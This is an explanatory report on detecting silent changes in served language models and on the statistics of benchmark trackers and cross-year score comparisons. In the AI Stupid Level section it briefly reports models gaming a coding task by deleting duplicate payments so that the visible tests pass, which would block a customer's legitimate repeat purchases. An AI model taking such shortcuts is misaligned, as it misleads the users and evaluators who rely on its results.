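Leshin and colleagues tested their fingerprinting system on models that they hosted themselves. They switched to a different model family, a newer version, different inference software and a copy that used 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, and the system detected each change at the next hourly fingerprint. When they lowered the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, detection took 18 fingerprints. They don't report detection rates from repeated trials, so these results are hard to compare with the AUC figures for the other methods.

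### Results from commercial endpoints

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 endpoints where nine companies offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and on the Wikipedia prompts its Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. At the time, only two of the nine companies disclosed that they used techniques that alter a model's answers.

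The largest study of changes over time is by Chauvin and colleagues, who sent their "x" to 189 endpoints from ten companies every hour for more than four months in 2025. They compared each 24 hours with the next, and flagged a change only when S rose above 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. These thresholds are strict enough to make false alarms unlikely, but unlike the permutation test, they do not have a known error rate. The method might also have missed a new version introduced gradually over a week, because no two consecutive days would have differed much.

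Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. This surprised the researchers, since users might expect a model with published weights to stay the same. The other three affected closed models on Microsoft's Azure and at xAI, including GPT-4o and Grok 4. One of the 34 was probably trivial, because the tokens the endpoint displayed had changed while their probabilities stayed exactly the same, which suggests that the change was in the software that converts tokens into text.

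In June and July 2025, the researchers had already written to some of the companies about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not answer. Lambda and Nebius replied that they could not share details, and Nebius added that it made changes regularly. None of the four confirmed or denied a particular change, so the results of such outside tests usually cannot be checked against a company's own account. Parasail is an exception, because it told Leshin and colleagues that it had changed hardware.

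In B3IT's field trial, researchers checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found 8 changes. One matched the public changelog of Together AI, which on January 29, 2026 had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model twice the size. Two more changes, to DeepSeek-V3-0324 at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, happened around the time Together AI redirected requests for that model too, but the timing is the only link between these events.

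Some endpoints vary so much that counting separate changes makes little sense. In November 2025, Leshin and colleagues tracked the open-weight model Kimi K2 at several companies. At DeepInfra, nearly every fingerprint differed enough from the previous one to count as a change. The endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, did not change.

These studies provide very little evidence about the closed models most people mean when they complain that AI has got worse. The log probability study detected no changes on 19 OpenAI endpoints over a combined 6.9 years of observation. If changes occur at random and at a steady rate, this result is still compatible with up to about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year, roughly half the average of 0.86 that the study found across all companies. The study covered models that report log probabilities, such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and its ten companies did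 not include Anthropic or Google. B3IT's trial favoured cheap endpoints, with an average price of $0.38 per million input tokens. The method cannot work where the company hides the model's reasoning, because the tester never sees the first token.

### Tests that work on current closed models

Two methods from 2026 cover the leading closed models. They were designed to catch resellers who charge for an expensive model and secretly supply a cheap one, so they compare the reseller's endpoint with the developer's own.

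Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, test a reseller's endpoint by asking the model to make five trivial choices, such as picking a letter, a number or a colour. Models have marked preferences among such options, and these preferences differ between models. The researchers store 1,000 answers to each question from the official endpoint, collect 50 to each from the reseller, and use a chi-squared test, a standard way of comparing counts, to get a p-value for each question. They then combine the five p-values so that one strong result still counts when the others are uninformative. For example, if one question has a p-value of 0.001 and the other four have 0.5, the combined value is about 0.005. On a set of 16 models that included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, the method clearly separated endpoints serving the claimed model from those serving a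 substitute, even within one model family. For the four models studied in more detail, it was right more than 99.5% of the time.

A tester could use the same stored answers to check whether the official endpoint itself changes later. But the researchers switched reasoning off or set it as low as possible, whereas customers mostly use these models with reasoning on. The method is also sensitive to settings. When the researchers gave GPT-6 Sol a neutral persona or a long, irrelevant introduction, its answers changed, and the test reported a discrepancy every time although the model was the same.

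Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, designed their test to ignore such differences. They ask a model for obscure numerical facts at the edge of its knowledge and keep the questions it reliably answers the same way, right or wrong. Another model is unlikely to make the same mistakes. When they varied the system prompt, the temperature and the use of retrieved documents on five models, Gao and colleagues' equality test rejected 29 of 30 endpoints that still served the right model, and KBF rejected none. Both methods detected all 60 substitutions.

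Fang and colleagues count those 29 rejections as false alarms. Under the definition P = Q they were correct, because a new system prompt or temperature does change the distribution of answers. KBF identifies which model is running, which is what a customer who suspects fraud needs to know. It would be poor at detecting a silent update that changed the model's instructions but not its knowledge. *AgentProv* (2026) instead compares only which tool a model chooses to use. Whether two models count as the same therefore depends partly on which outputs the tester compares.

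### Four cases that strain the definition

Parasail switched hardware in December 2025, and nothing suggests that it also changed the weights. But its answers shifted, so by the definition P = Q its customers got a different model, and Stability Monitor was right to report a change. A customer whose program depends on the exact form of the answers would want to know, while someone worried that the company had substituted a cheaper model would call it a false alarm. The test cannot distinguish a hardware change from a model substitution.

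Before auditing any endpoints, Gao and colleagues had to decide how much a lower-precision copy could differ from the original and still count as the same model. They accepted 32-bit and 16-bit versions of Llama as genuine, but not 8-bit copies, and failed an endpoint only if it differed from both accepted versions. They based this choice on their judgement of common industry practice, not on statistics. If a company sells an 8-bit copy under the original name, whether it is selling the same model depends on what it has promised.

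When Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort in March 2026, the weights again stayed the same. The distribution of answers changed for people who used the product's default setting, but not for testers who set the effort explicitly through the API. Both groups would have been right about what they observed, so a claim that a model has or hasn't changed means little without the settings. Tests that read only one token might have missed this change even inside the product, because less effort mostly means less reasoning, and the first token could have stayed as likely as before. Chauvin and colleagues concede a similar point about companies that shorten answers at busy times.

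The hardest case is a fault that affects few requests, such as Anthropic's routing error of August 2025 in its early days. If a share s of requests gets answers from a distribution R instead of the original P, the endpoint follows the mixture (1 − s)P + sR. This differs from P however small s is, so strictly speaking the model has changed. But the distance that equality testing measures shrinks with the square of s. At 0.8%, the share when the error began, it is about 1/15,600 of the distance between P and R, and even at 16%, the share in the worst hour, it is about 1/39. No test of this kind could detect the 0.8% case with a few hundred requests. Fang and colleagues' version of KBF for partial substitution reached 95% detection in simulations only when the substitute handled at least 15% to 55% of requests, depending on the models.

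Sticky routing makes the problem worse, because one tester may reach the wrong servers on almost every request and another on none. In *Ventor-QTest*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) therefore treat an endpoint as a process that can behave differently from one period to the next, rather than as a single distribution. They distinguish between its average deviation from a reference and its occasional extreme deviations. An endpoint can be close to the reference on average and still deviate sharply now and then. To learn how often that happens, a tester needs measurements from many separate periods, and preferably from several accounts.

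### Why a change need not be a decline

The distance in equality testing, the statistic S and the energy distance are all symmetric, meaning they stay the same if the old and new answers swap places. Improving a model will produce the same reading as damaging it to the same extent, so none of them can show whether the model got better or worse.

The size of a change is only a limited guide to its effect on accuracy. Gao and colleagues compared the distance between pairs of Llama endpoints with the gap in their accuracy on a programming benchmark. They found a moderate relationship, with distance accounting for about 39% of the variation in the gaps (R² = 0.392). Some pairs were far apart but equally accurate. In one such pair, both endpoints failed almost all the tasks, one by writing faulty code and the other by writing nonsense.

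Wu and colleagues found even less of a connection between how much an endpoint deviates and how well it performs. They compared six outside companies' endpoints for a DeepSeek model with DeepSeek's own, and all six differed from it. The size of the difference had little to do with their scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The researchers say a deviation may hurt, leave unchanged or occasionally improve the result of a task. Long tasks might be more sensitive to deviations. At DigitalOcean, which had the most extreme deviations, the pass rate on a benchmark of command-line tasks fell from 82.6% for the quarter of tasks that relied least on the model's output to 13.6% for the quarter that relied on it most. But long tasks are usually harder anyway, the gap between DigitalOcean and the comparison endpoint did not grow steadily with length, and the researchers ran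 the benchmark and measured deviation at different times.

If P equals Q for every prompt, any worse results a customer sees must come from chance or from something other than the model, such as the harness or the tasks. But no actual test establishes that P equals Q for every prompt. An endpoint that still answers "x" with the same first token may have become worse at long programming sessions, and finding out requires giving it such tasks and marking the results.

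## Whether a pass rate has really fallen

MarginLab tests Claude Code on programming tasks every day, and in late January 2026 its tracker showed a statistically significant fall in the pass rate. A member of Anthropic's Claude Code team then confirmed that the product had developed a fault that week. The fault lasted three days at most and the tracker's figure covered a month, so the two reports may support each other less than they seem to. Judging whether the tracker picked up the fault requires knowing how much a pass rate varies by chance.

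### MarginLab's daily run

The tasks come from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark released by Scale. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 professional software projects, according to the company's research site, Scale Labs. The 731 public tasks come from projects with licences such as the GPL, which require people who distribute modified versions to share their code too. Scale expects this to deter AI companies from training on these tasks. OpenAI says the model has to add a feature to an existing program so that new tests pass and the old functions still work. A run is one attempt at one task, and it either passes or fails.

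*Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes MarginLab's tracker as it stood in spring 2026. MarginLab runs 50 tasks a day in Claude Code's command-line program, without a custom harness. It publishes daily, weekly and monthly pass rates, and reports a degradation if any of them differs significantly from the baseline. A change had to reach 13.8 percentage points to count as significant for 50 runs, 4.8 points for 350 and 2.3 points for 1,400. MarginLab also runs a series for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

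### What 50 runs can detect

MarginLab treats each run as the toss of a biased coin. If the true pass rate is p, the results of n runs scatter around it with a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

and about 95% of results land within 1.96 standard errors of p. In January 2026 the baseline was 58%. For 50 runs, the standard error is √(0.58 × 0.42 / 50), or 7 points, which gives a margin of 13.7 points. An agent that has not changed at all will therefore score anywhere between 44% and 72% on an ordinary day.

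A small decline is easily lost in a range that wide. The number of runs needed to detect a fall from p₀ to p₁ with 80% power, using a two-sided test at the 5% level, is

n = (1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₀ − p₁)²

Detecting a fall from 58% to 55% takes about 2,100 runs, or six weeks of testing at 50 runs a day. The other figures in this table rest on the same assumptions.

| Runs | Days of testing | 95% margin (points) | Power for a 3-point fall | Power for a 10-point fall |
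|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 13.7 | 6% | 30% |
| 200 | 4 | 6.8 | 14% | 81% |
| 350 | 7 | 5.2 | 21% | 96% |
| 1,400 | 28 | 2.6 | 62% | over 99% |
| 2,135 | 43 | 2.1 | 80% | over 99% |

A tracker like this can catch a serious breakdown within a week. It will usually miss a fault that lowers the pass rate by 3 points for four days, so a chart that shows no significant drop is no evidence that such a fault did not happen. MarginLab's weekly and monthly thresholds are also slightly lower than the margins in the table. If the simple formula is right, a threshold of 2.3 points for 1,400 runs gives a false alarm about 8% of the time instead of 5%.

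One of the creators of SWE-bench, the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro is modelled on, recommended running each of 300 tasks five or ten times a day. That would cut the daily margin of error to between 1.8 and 2.5 points, but would take 30 to 60 times as many runs.

Recording more than pass or fail is a cheaper way to learn more from 50 runs. MarginLab also logs tokens, cost, running time and the number of tool calls. If the output length for a given task typically varies by 30% between runs, the average over 50 tasks varies by only about 4%. A 15% cut in how much the model writes would then show up within a day more than 90% of the time. That would give the tester a reason to look closer, but it would not count as a decline by itself, since a model can write less and solve just as many tasks.

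### Fixed tasks, uncertain baselines and bad days

The coin-toss formula exaggerates the noise if the tracker uses the same tasks every day. Suppose that of 50 fixed tasks, Claude Code always solves 20, never solves 12 and solves the other 18 half the time. Its average is still 58%, but only the 18 uncertain tasks add any variation. The standard error drops from 7 points to 4.2 and the daily margin from 13.7 to 8.3. Detecting a 3-point fall then takes about 790 runs, or 16 days instead of 43. However, the result applies only to those 50 tasks, and Claude Code could get worse at other work without any change in its pass rate on them.

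With fixed tasks, a tester can also make a paired comparison, checking how each task's result changed instead of comparing two totals. Suppose the agent passes 29 of 50 tasks one day and 23 on a later day. If the two days used unrelated sets of tasks, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 23% of the time, a p-value of 0.23. But if the tasks were the same, and six went from pass to fail while none went the other way, the p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 0.03. If eight went from pass to fail and two went the other way, the totals are the same but the p-value is 0.11. The pass rates alone cannot distinguish these cases, so readers can make a paired comparison only if the tracker publishes the result for each task.

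The formula is also too optimistic because it treats the baseline as exactly known, although MarginLab had to estimate it from a limited number of runs. If both rates are estimates, detecting a fall from 58% to 55% takes about 4,300 runs before the change and another 4,300 after it. Each set of runs would take nearly three months.

The formula also assumes that runs are independent, but a slow server or a faulty test machine can spoil many runs on the same day. If such conditions make the true pass rate vary by about 3 points from day to day, the margin for a single day grows only from 13.7 to 14.9 points. The effect matters more over a month. Extra runs on the same day do not average out these daily swings, so only testing on more days can reduce the error they add.

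### The alarm of January 2026

At the end of January, a user posted a link to the tracker on Hacker News, a programmers' forum, and wrote that it showed a significant drop of about 4% over the past month. MarginLab's monthly pass rate was then 54%, from 655 runs, against the baseline of 58%. A member of the Claude Code team named Thariq replied in the discussion, which the site frontpage reproduces, that a fault in the harness had entered the product on January 26 and that the team had rolled it back on January 28, as soon as they found it. Asked whether Anthropic tested for degradation internally, Thariq said that it did, that harnesses were hard to evaluate, and that the team had since added tests for this specific fault. Thariq did not explain what the fault was.

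With 655 runs and a known baseline, the margin of error is 3.8 points, so a fall of 4 points is only just significant (p = 0.04). Several commenters criticized the assumption that the baseline is known. One pointed out that the old and new rates are both uncertain, but MarginLab's rule seemed to allow for uncertainty in only one. Another asked why the chart began on January 8 when the model, Opus 4.5, had come out in November. If the first results were high by chance, later ones would look like a decline.

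The first objection is correct. For a 4-point fall over 655 runs to be significant, the baseline would need more than 5,000 runs. At 50 runs a day, that would take over 100 days, but Opus 4.5 had been available for only about two months. Even with a perfect baseline, daily swings of 3 points would widen the margin of error to about 4 points.

The fall may still have been real. If the tracker reused the same 50 tasks, and their results varied as in the example with 18 uncertain tasks, the standard error for 655 runs would be 1.2 points. Compared with a baseline of another 655 runs, the fall would then be statistically significant, with a p-value of about 0.02. Whether the fall was more than chance therefore depends on how consistently Claude Code passed or failed each task, which the monthly percentages do not show.

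Even if the fall was real, the fault Thariq described can hardly explain all of it. In three days, at 50 runs a day, it could have affected at most 150 of the 655 runs. If the other 505 passed at the baseline rate of 58%, they contributed about 293 of the roughly 354 passes. That leaves about 61 passes from the 150 affected runs, a rate of 41%. To explain the whole fall, the fault would have had to cut Claude Code's pass rate by about 17 points on those days.

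A broken harness could cause a drop that large, but the drop would probably have shown in the daily figures. If the true rate were 41%, there would be about a 95% chance that at least one of the three days fell below 44%, more than 14 points under the baseline. A commenter who had looked at the charts wrote that the 95% intervals "pretty much always" covered the baseline, and compared the baseline with a result of 50%. A single day at 50% is weak evidence either way, because an agent with a true rate of 41% would score 50% or higher on about one day in nine, and an agent still at 58% would score 50% or lower on about one day in six.

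A milder fault combined with some bad luck fits these figures better. If the affected runs passed at 50%, the fault accounts for 1.8 of the 4 points. The other 505 runs then passed at about 55%. If their true rate was 58%, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in five. The gap could also mean that the baseline was a little too high. Thariq confirmed that Claude Code had a fault, but not that its performance had declined over a month. The tracker did not lead Anthropic to the fault, since the team had already rolled it back when the thread appeared.

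The natural check would have been whether the pass rate recovered after January 28. But confirming a 4-point rise takes about 1,200 runs, or 24 days, and by spring MarginLab was testing a new model, Opus 4.6.

Many people in the thread suspected that Anthropic was secretly serving a cheaper model at busy times. The commenter antirez replied that if Anthropic were substituting its smaller Sonnet 4.5, the chart should drop to Sonnet's level on some days and return on others. Nobody could check this because MarginLab had not published a pass rate for Sonnet on the same tasks. Having that pass rate would let people test for a specific substitution, not just for any change.

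### Testing every day without constant alarms

When nothing has changed, a daily test at the 5% level gives a false alarm on one day in 20, or about 18 a year. Half of these will be apparent improvements. The chance of at least one false alarm in any 30 days is 79%, and MarginLab's weekly and monthly tests raise it further. After a real 3-point fall, the daily test shows a decline on about 6% of days, compared with 2.5% when nothing has changed, so a single daily alarm is weak evidence of a fall.

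*I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*, a post by Brown, a developer who sells access to competing models through one service, shows how tempting it is to read too much into the latest figure. Brown also uses SWE-Bench Pro and gives each model its own baseline, the median of its first 14 days. Claude Code's baseline rose from about 54% with Opus 4.6 to 65% with Opus 4.7. After about a month near 65%, the latest pass rate was about 52%, which Brown called a real decline past the significance threshold. If the 52% is one day's result from 50 runs, the margin around 65% is 13.2 points, and a 13-point fall lies just inside it. If it is the average of a whole week, chance is an unlikely explanation. Brown advises ignoring one bad day but taking a bad week seriously.

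The 11-point improvement between the two Claude models is more reliable, because it compares two two-week periods. Brown also concludes that three versions of Codex, at 58%, 54% and 56%, show no change. With 50 runs a day, the difference between two such baselines has a margin of error of about 6.5 points, so one version could be several points better or worse than another without the chart showing it.

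The simplest way to limit false alarms from repeated testing is to require stronger evidence each time. The Bonferroni correction does this by dividing the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Spreading a 5% risk over 365 daily tests raises the margin for 50 runs from 13.7 to about 27 points, so the pass rate would have to drop to 31% before the tracker reacted. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, a study of continuous monitoring presented at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, found that the correction reduced false alarms but often made detectors miss more real changes.

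Sequential tests avoid much of this drawback by accumulating evidence from day to day, as Leshin and colleagues' e-values do. A common version keeps a running total of how far each result falls below the baseline. On MarginLab's scale, a standard approximation suggests that a test tuned to detect 3-point falls could average one false alarm a year and still detect a real fall of that size after about 29 days. With the less noisy fixed tasks from the earlier example, the delay drops to about 14 days. Both figures again assume the baseline is known.

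AI Stupid Level uses a relative of this method, the Page-Hinkley test, which its *How we test AI models and detect drift* describes in full. Each day the program takes the average score so far, subtracts the day's score and a tolerance of 1 point, and adds the result to a running total. It raises an alarm when the total has climbed more than 30 points above its lowest value. Random ups and downs mostly cancel out, but if a model that has long averaged 90 drops to 85, each day adds about 4 points, and the total passes 30 on the eighth day. After a fall of only 2 points, the total grows by 1 point a day at first, but the running average gradually sinks towards the new level, so the program may never raise an alarm.

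The company tested the method by adding artificial declines to simulated scores. With day-to-day noise of 3 points, it detected every sustained 5-point fall within 30 days, usually within a week, and 88% of 3-point falls. False alarms occurred about once in 4,400 days, but once in 180 days when the noise was 5 points. Because the tool-use scores are noisy, the company set a higher threshold for them and requires the total to stay above it for three days in a row.

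These are low rates for one detector, but AI Stupid Level runs 75, one for each of three test suites on each of 25 models. If all 75 had noise of 3 points and used the ordinary threshold, there would be a false alarm about every two months. According to AI Stupid Level, all 75 were active on November 8, 2026, and none had fired. This makes a recent, lasting fall of 5 points or more unlikely for any of the models, if the simulations resemble the real scores. The company says the test will miss falls of about 2 points or less.

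AI Stupid Level's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives combined scores of 91 for Opus 4.6 and 95 for Opus 5.5, so an unnoticed 2-point fall could equal half the gap between them. The company had tracked Opus 5 since July 25, but its detectors restart when the tests change, and on November 13 they had only 50 to 52 days of history. A decline in August would already be part of the baseline.

AI Stupid Level's coding suite is much smaller than MarginLab's but repeats each task more often. The model attempts each of its seven tasks seven times per round. Six of the tasks give the model a small faulty program and a user's complaint, and hidden tests make up three quarters of the score on these six. In one task, a program wrongly records some payments twice. Deleting any payment with the same amount as another passes the visible tests, but it also stops a customer from buying the same thing twice. In one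 round, eight of 18 models' attempts took this shortcut.

For each task the company keeps only the median of the seven attempts, which reduces noise from unlucky answers but can also hide a loss of reliability. If each attempt simply passes or fails, and a model's chance of passing drops from 90% to 80%, its chance of passing at least four times out of seven drops only from 99.7% to 96.7%. A user who asks once would face the full ten-point drop. A separate consistency score, worth 10% of the total, partly makes up for this.

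An earlier version of the site did not work as described. *How AI Stupid Meter Detects LLM Degradation* (lmmx, January 2026) presents Claude Code's review of the site's public code. The review quotes a "simplified" Page-Hinkley test that added each new value to the old total and then subtracted the old total, so it kept only the latest value and accumulated nothing. Another part of the program set each p-value to one of four fixed numbers, such as 0.03, according to the size of the difference, rather than calculating it. The company has since published a different method and its measured error rates, but outsiders still cannot rerun the whole test because the company keeps the tasks private to stop model providers from optimising for them.

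### Other reasons for a lower score

Even a statistically significant fall can be caused by the test rather than the model. Until September 2026, AI Stupid Level's hourly check cut answers off at 500 tokens, so a model that started to reason at greater length could lose points without getting worse. The check also reported an incident whenever a model's 24-hour average fell by 10%, without testing whether chance could explain the fall. It produced 446 of the incidents that the company later retracted. The new version allows 4,000 tokens and reports an incident only when the fall is at least 12 points and the p-value is below 0.01.

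The same company found a fault in its tool-use suite, which had been returning the results of a model's actions as ordinary chat text. Some models then repeated the action as if it had not happened. The company acknowledges that the suite was partly measuring how models handled its message format. A new model version that handles the format differently will appear to have gained or lost ability, as happened with GPT-4's code in 2023.

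Flaky tests, which sometimes reject correct code, also add noise. A tracker can check for them by storing some old solutions and rerunning the tests on them each day. Because the code stays the same, any change in the results must come from the tests or the machine that runs them. If a task's tests reject every correct solution, a flaw that audits of SWE-Bench Pro look for, the task will not cause false alarms, but it cannot reveal a decline either.

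Trackers have to decide whether problems caused by busy servers count as failures. The SWE-bench creator who commented on MarginLab's tracker listed overloaded servers as a source of random variation. Others answered that customers want to know about worse service under load. Both have a point. The pass rate should reflect any drop in quality if the company quietly gives worse answers when its servers are busy. But if the server returns an error message, a person would wait and try again, so recording a failed task exaggerates the loss. AI Stupid Level excludes errors in its hourly check from the score, along with any coding task that a provider refuses to answer.

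A tracker that runs once a day can miss a problem that occurs only at certain hours. One developer in the thread felt that both Claude Code and Codex got worse in the European afternoon, when American users come online, but admitted that tiredness might explain it. A tracker that always runs in the morning cannot test this impression. If its starting time moves from morning to afternoon, a regular daily pattern could look like a decline.

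The effects of new Claude Code releases are harder to separate from changes in the model, because MarginLab always installs the latest release. Some users had traced a decline to version 2.0.76 and gone back to 2.0.62. Another commenter noticed that the default option after planning a task had changed to clearing the session's history before the work begins, and thought this might hurt benchmark results. Running an older release alongside the latest one would help, because a fall in both would point to the service or the test machine, while a fall in only the new release would point to the harness. But splitting 50 daily runs between two releases leaves 25 for each, which gives a margin of error of about 27 points for the difference between them.

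Code Canary does not use fixed tasks. Benenson asks developers whether the agent finished the job, how good the code was and how many corrections it needed, and publishes the combined ratings. This can catch faults like the idle-session bug, but the developers who respond and the work they give the agent change from week to week. If frustrated users install the tool because of a rumour that Claude has got worse, Claude's ratings will fall even if the model has not changed. The site can group ratings by language, task type and project size, which accounts for some differences in the work but not for who chooses to respond.

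## Whether scores from different years can be compared

Rerunning the same tasks every day can show whether a product got worse this month. Showing whether models have improved or declined over several years requires comparable scores, so evaluators have to give every model the same questions through the same harness, with the same token limit and effort setting, and score the answers the same way. The best-known benchmarks rarely keep all of this fixed for even a year.

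### FrontierMath from 5% to 97.6%

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that no model had solved. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, according to henry (2026) in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*.

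The two scores come from different tests. In November 2025 Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens, because they kept running out, and reran only some recent, strong models, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The corrected version came out on June 12. It repaired 12 of Tier 4's 50 problems and dropped seven, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The evaluators also differ, since the 97.6% is OpenAI's own figure. Epoch AI had warned that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness, more computing or a different subset of problems for earlier results.

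These changes can't explain a rise of more than 90 points. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* gives an error rate of 40% for the old Tier 4, so even a perfect model would have scored about 60%. Dividing the July 2025 score of 5% by 0.6 gives about 8%. The bigger token budget might also have raised scores somewhat, but models clearly got much better at these problems.

The correction matters more over short periods. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on the old problems, and henry reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0% on the corrected ones, an apparent gain of 45 points. If GPT-5.4 Pro got no credit for faulty problems, its rescaled score is about 63%, and more than half of the apparent gain came from repairing the test.

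Tier 4 now has 41 private problems, and a model that solves 40 of them scores 97.6%. A better model could solve only one more, and two models that solved all 41 would be impossible to rank. Epoch AI has moved on to harder tests, including FrontierMath Erdős, which requires complete proofs of 68 open problems. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them. Adding that result to a graph of Tier 4 scores would show a drop from 98% to 3% and wrongly suggest that mathematical ability had declined.

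Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert questions from many disciplines, has also changed. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, January 2025) reported a best score of 8%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 74.2% for Fable 5.2 with tools. The exam's makers have also issued a refined version with 1,000 questions, HLE-Diamond, on which Artificial Analysis measured 68% for Claude Opus 5.5 in October 2026. The 74.2% and 68% scores come from different models, question sets and evaluators, so they do not show which model is better. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists HLE-Diamond among the nine tests in its current index. Earlier in the year, the index used the original exam.

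### Leaked answers and faulty tests

SWE-bench tests whether models can repair real faults in public Python projects. The model gets a description of the fault and the code from before the repair, and hidden tests check its solution. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers select 500 sound tasks, which became SWE-bench Verified. In the six months to February 2026 the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI examined whether the models or the tasks explained the slow progress.

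OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some hidden tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, and others checked for fixes that the task had not requested. If nobody could pass those 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. Flaws in the test may therefore explain most of the slowdown in progress near 80%.

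OpenAI also looked for contamination, which occurs when test questions or answers get into a model's training data. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, while another model checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. All three models could reproduce original repairs or details of the wording for some tasks. In one case Gemini needed only the task's identification number. This shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how many points this added to their scores.

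Contamination and faulty tests can combine to raise scores. In one task, the hidden tests required a parameter called edit_only, which the description did not clearly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it had learned the parameter from a later version of the software. A model that had not learned it could write a good repair and still fail. On tasks like this one, a rising score can mean that newer models were trained on more of the project's later history.

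OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark that MarginLab's daily tracker uses. It withdrew that recommendation on July 8, according to Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents and a researcher who checked their work counted 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers counted 249. OpenAI's own models compete on this benchmark, but a contributor to the discussion *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* independently checked the whole set and also found serious problems, judging 15% to 24% of the cases unsolvable.

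The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had meanwhile reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. By the lower count, only 531 tasks were sound, so the leading model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. About 30 of the broken tasks had tests so lenient that they could accept an incomplete solution. For the other 26 or more passes, the model may have guessed what the hidden tests required or remembered the original code, or the auditors may have classed some merely awkward tasks as broken.

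### One model, several scores

OpenAI's audit reports that the best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The 23.3% was GPT-5's score. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* page reports a later GPT-5 score of 36.3%, with up to 250 turns and no cost limit, and the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* page now lists the model at 41.8%. Looser limits probably explain much of this increase. Measured from 41.8%, the improvement to 80.3% is about 39 points instead of 57.

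Scale's leaderboard still mixes runs with a 50-turn limit and runs with a 250-turn limit. It lists GPT-5.2 at 29.9%, well below the older GPT-5, but a reader cannot conclude that performance declined without checking that both models had the same limit.

Several organisations have tested the same models on SWE-Bench Pro, and their results differ by up to 16 points.

| Model | Developer's figure | Scale | CAIS, uniform harness | CAIS, OpenAI's Codex |
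|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7% | 59.1% | 50.5% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | – | 38.3% | 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4% | 51.9% | 56.7% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.6% | 45.9% | 51.4% | – |

Scale puts GPT-5.4 seven points ahead of Opus 4.6, while CAIS puts it six points behind. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because with 731 tasks the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 2.6 points, and each gap is more than twice that. The harnesses are a more likely cause. CAIS runs every model in Terminus-2, which offers a command line and no special tools, while Scale ran both models in a different simple harness, mini-swe-agent. GPT-5.4 did better when CAIS ran it in OpenAI's own Codex.

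The choice of evaluator also affects how much Claude seems to have improved from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. The gain is 1.8 points by Anthropic's figures, 5.3 by CAIS's and 6.0 by Scale's. Scale used the mini-swe-agent harness for the newer model but not for the older one, so part of the gain it measured may come from the harness.

CAIS also hid the project's history and blocked GitHub's addresses. Otherwise, a model in a harness with free access to a command line could search the history for the original repair or download the repaired code from GitHub. Without these protections, a score may partly reflect a model's skill at finding the existing repair.

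The harness had an even larger effect on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules a player has to work out. The nonprofit ARC Prize tested all companies' models with the same simple harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that this harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

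ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's settings. With OpenAI's settings and no reasoning effort, Astra scored 96.7%, far more than with maximum effort in the standard harness. News reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which came from the standard harness. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage did this. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

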